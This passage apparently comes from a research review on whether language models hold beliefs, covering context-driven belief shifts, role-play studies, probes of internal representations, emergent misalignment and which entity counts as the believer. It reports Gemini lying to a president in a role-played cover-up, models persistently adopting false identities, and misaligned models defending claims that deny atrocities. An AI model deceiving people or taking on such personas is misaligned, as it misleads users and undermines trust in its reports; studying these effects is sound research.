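Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time. This is a serious difficulty for both approaches, because the text a model has already read can change what it seems to believe. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) calls such a change in a model's answers or actions a "belief shift", whether someone was trying to persuade the model or it was only reading for a task. Some shifts support ascribing beliefs to the model, since beliefs ought to respond to evidence. But an interpreter often can't tell whether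 a model has learned something, is playing a part or is saying what it knows to be false.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives two examples. In the first, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who is hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that all the documents were safe, but wrote its answer like a scene from a novel, describing the agent's posture and racing pulse. When a user tells the model that it can stop role-playing in such a scene, it nearly always describes itself as Gemini again. In the second example, the prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model. Gemini then kept claiming to be Qwen, and it was very hard to get it to stop. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, so Smith and colleagues doubt that it was just following instructions.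 They think the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself.

Smith and colleagues adopt Dennett's approach and explain why it is harder to apply to language models than to animals. An observer can usually guess an animal's desires (to feed, flee, fight or mate) and infer its beliefs from what it does, but a language model's desires and beliefs are both in doubt. If a model only converses, observers also can't compare what it says with what it does otherwise, so models that use software tools offer better evidence.

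A representational realist will want to know whether role-play changes a model's internal representations. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play ten historical figures, such as Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They used probes to see how the models represented claims that these characters would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light waves travel through an invisible ether. A prompt alone made Llama 3.3 70B identify itself as the character every time, but it hardly changed how the model represented such claims.

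They also tried two kinds of further training. One used 300 answers written in character, while the other, Open Character Training, used a written account of the character's voice and outlook. For comparison, they studied "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure computer code, makes a model behave badly in general. To test the models' behaviour, they put a false claim into a model's mouth, told it that many experts disagreed, and recorded whether it stood by the claim. They also asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

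| Training | Internal shift from "false" (0) towards "true" (1) | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row isn't strictly comparable with the others because it involves different claims. Its internal shift is for claims that deny historical atrocities or endorse those who committed them. The second row shows how the two theories of belief can lead to different conclusions. Models with Open Character Training defended their characters' claims about as firmly as the misaligned models defended theirs, so an interpretivist has similar grounds for ascribing belief to both. A realist who trusts the probe will say that the models with Open Character Training moved only slightly towards believing what they say. Sturgeon and colleagues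 acknowledge that the probe may track something else, such as how likely a statement is to appear.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a direction in the internal states of Gemma 3 that separated factual answers from non-factual ones. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave it some examples, the direction reversed. They suspected that it had tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, so they looked for a direction that still separated the answers correctly on opposite day. After a conversation in which the model appeared to claim consciousness or spiritual powers, that direction also reversed for questions on the topic of the conversation, but it stayed roughly the same for basic scientific facts.

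Replaying a script from another model had a similar effect on Gemma, even though Gemma hadn't taken part in the original conversation. A science fiction story plainly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect. This may help to explain why Sturgeon and colleagues' historical prompts changed so little inside the model, since telling a model to be Darwin clearly signals that it is playing a part. A probe that works at the start of a conversation may mislead later on, so researchers who look inside models face the same problem of context as those who study behaviour.

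### Model, conversation or character

If Gemini believes in one conversation that it is Qwen and in another that it is Gemini, it seems to contradict itself, unless each belief belongs to a separate conversation. In that case, the conflict is like a disagreement between two people.

Beckmann and Butlin compare several candidates for what holds the beliefs. One is the model itself, meaning its design and weights. The philosopher David Chalmers objects that a model in this sense is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that its behaviour differs too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip handles many conversations at once. A third candidate is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation,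 wherever the computing takes place. Chalmers prefers the "thread", which continues even if the company switches to a different model partway through the conversation.

Smolin and Wilder found evidence for ascribing beliefs both to the model and to the instance. They had two models reason about a case in five separate attempts, then asked for a probability five times after each attempt. About half the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences in the reasoning the model had just produced. A degree of belief inferred from one attempt helped to predict answers after another, but usually less well than one inferred from the same attempt. An observer predicting the next answer can therefore start with the current conversation, though the model's other conversations also help.

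The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that only the transcript and the weights persist through a conversation, and calls the apparent partner an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also carries internal information forward from token to token. When researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a state representing "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line, and then steered the line towards that word. If another model had taken over after the first few words, it would have received the text without that state, and might have finished with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

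They also take seriously the idea that the believer is a persona, a stable character that the model can adopt. Some users coax chatbots into playing a character that claims to be conscious, which Chalmers calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation of this kind and asked it ten times who it was, and it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. When they altered the internal information stored from its earlier replies but left the text unchanged, it called itself a language model every time. Aura therefore depended on internal states that researchers could find and change, not just on how someone reads the transcript.

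On this view, a conversation that drifts from the ordinary assistant to Aura contains two believers, one after the other. A difficulty is that the second has full access to the first one's memories from the start. People usually say that somebody whose character changes after a brain injury is still the same person, and the two cases seem similar.

Dividing a system into personas carries the same risk as dividing a mind, since a new persona for every inconsistent answer would make any model look consistent. A persona is worth positing only if it predicts answers on many subjects. Aura and the misaligned character may pass this test, because training a model on a few hundred claims to be conscious, or on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, changes its answers on many other subjects. The surgeon riddle gives no reason to posit a persona who thinks that dead mothers can operate, so it is simpler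 to say that the model made a mistake.
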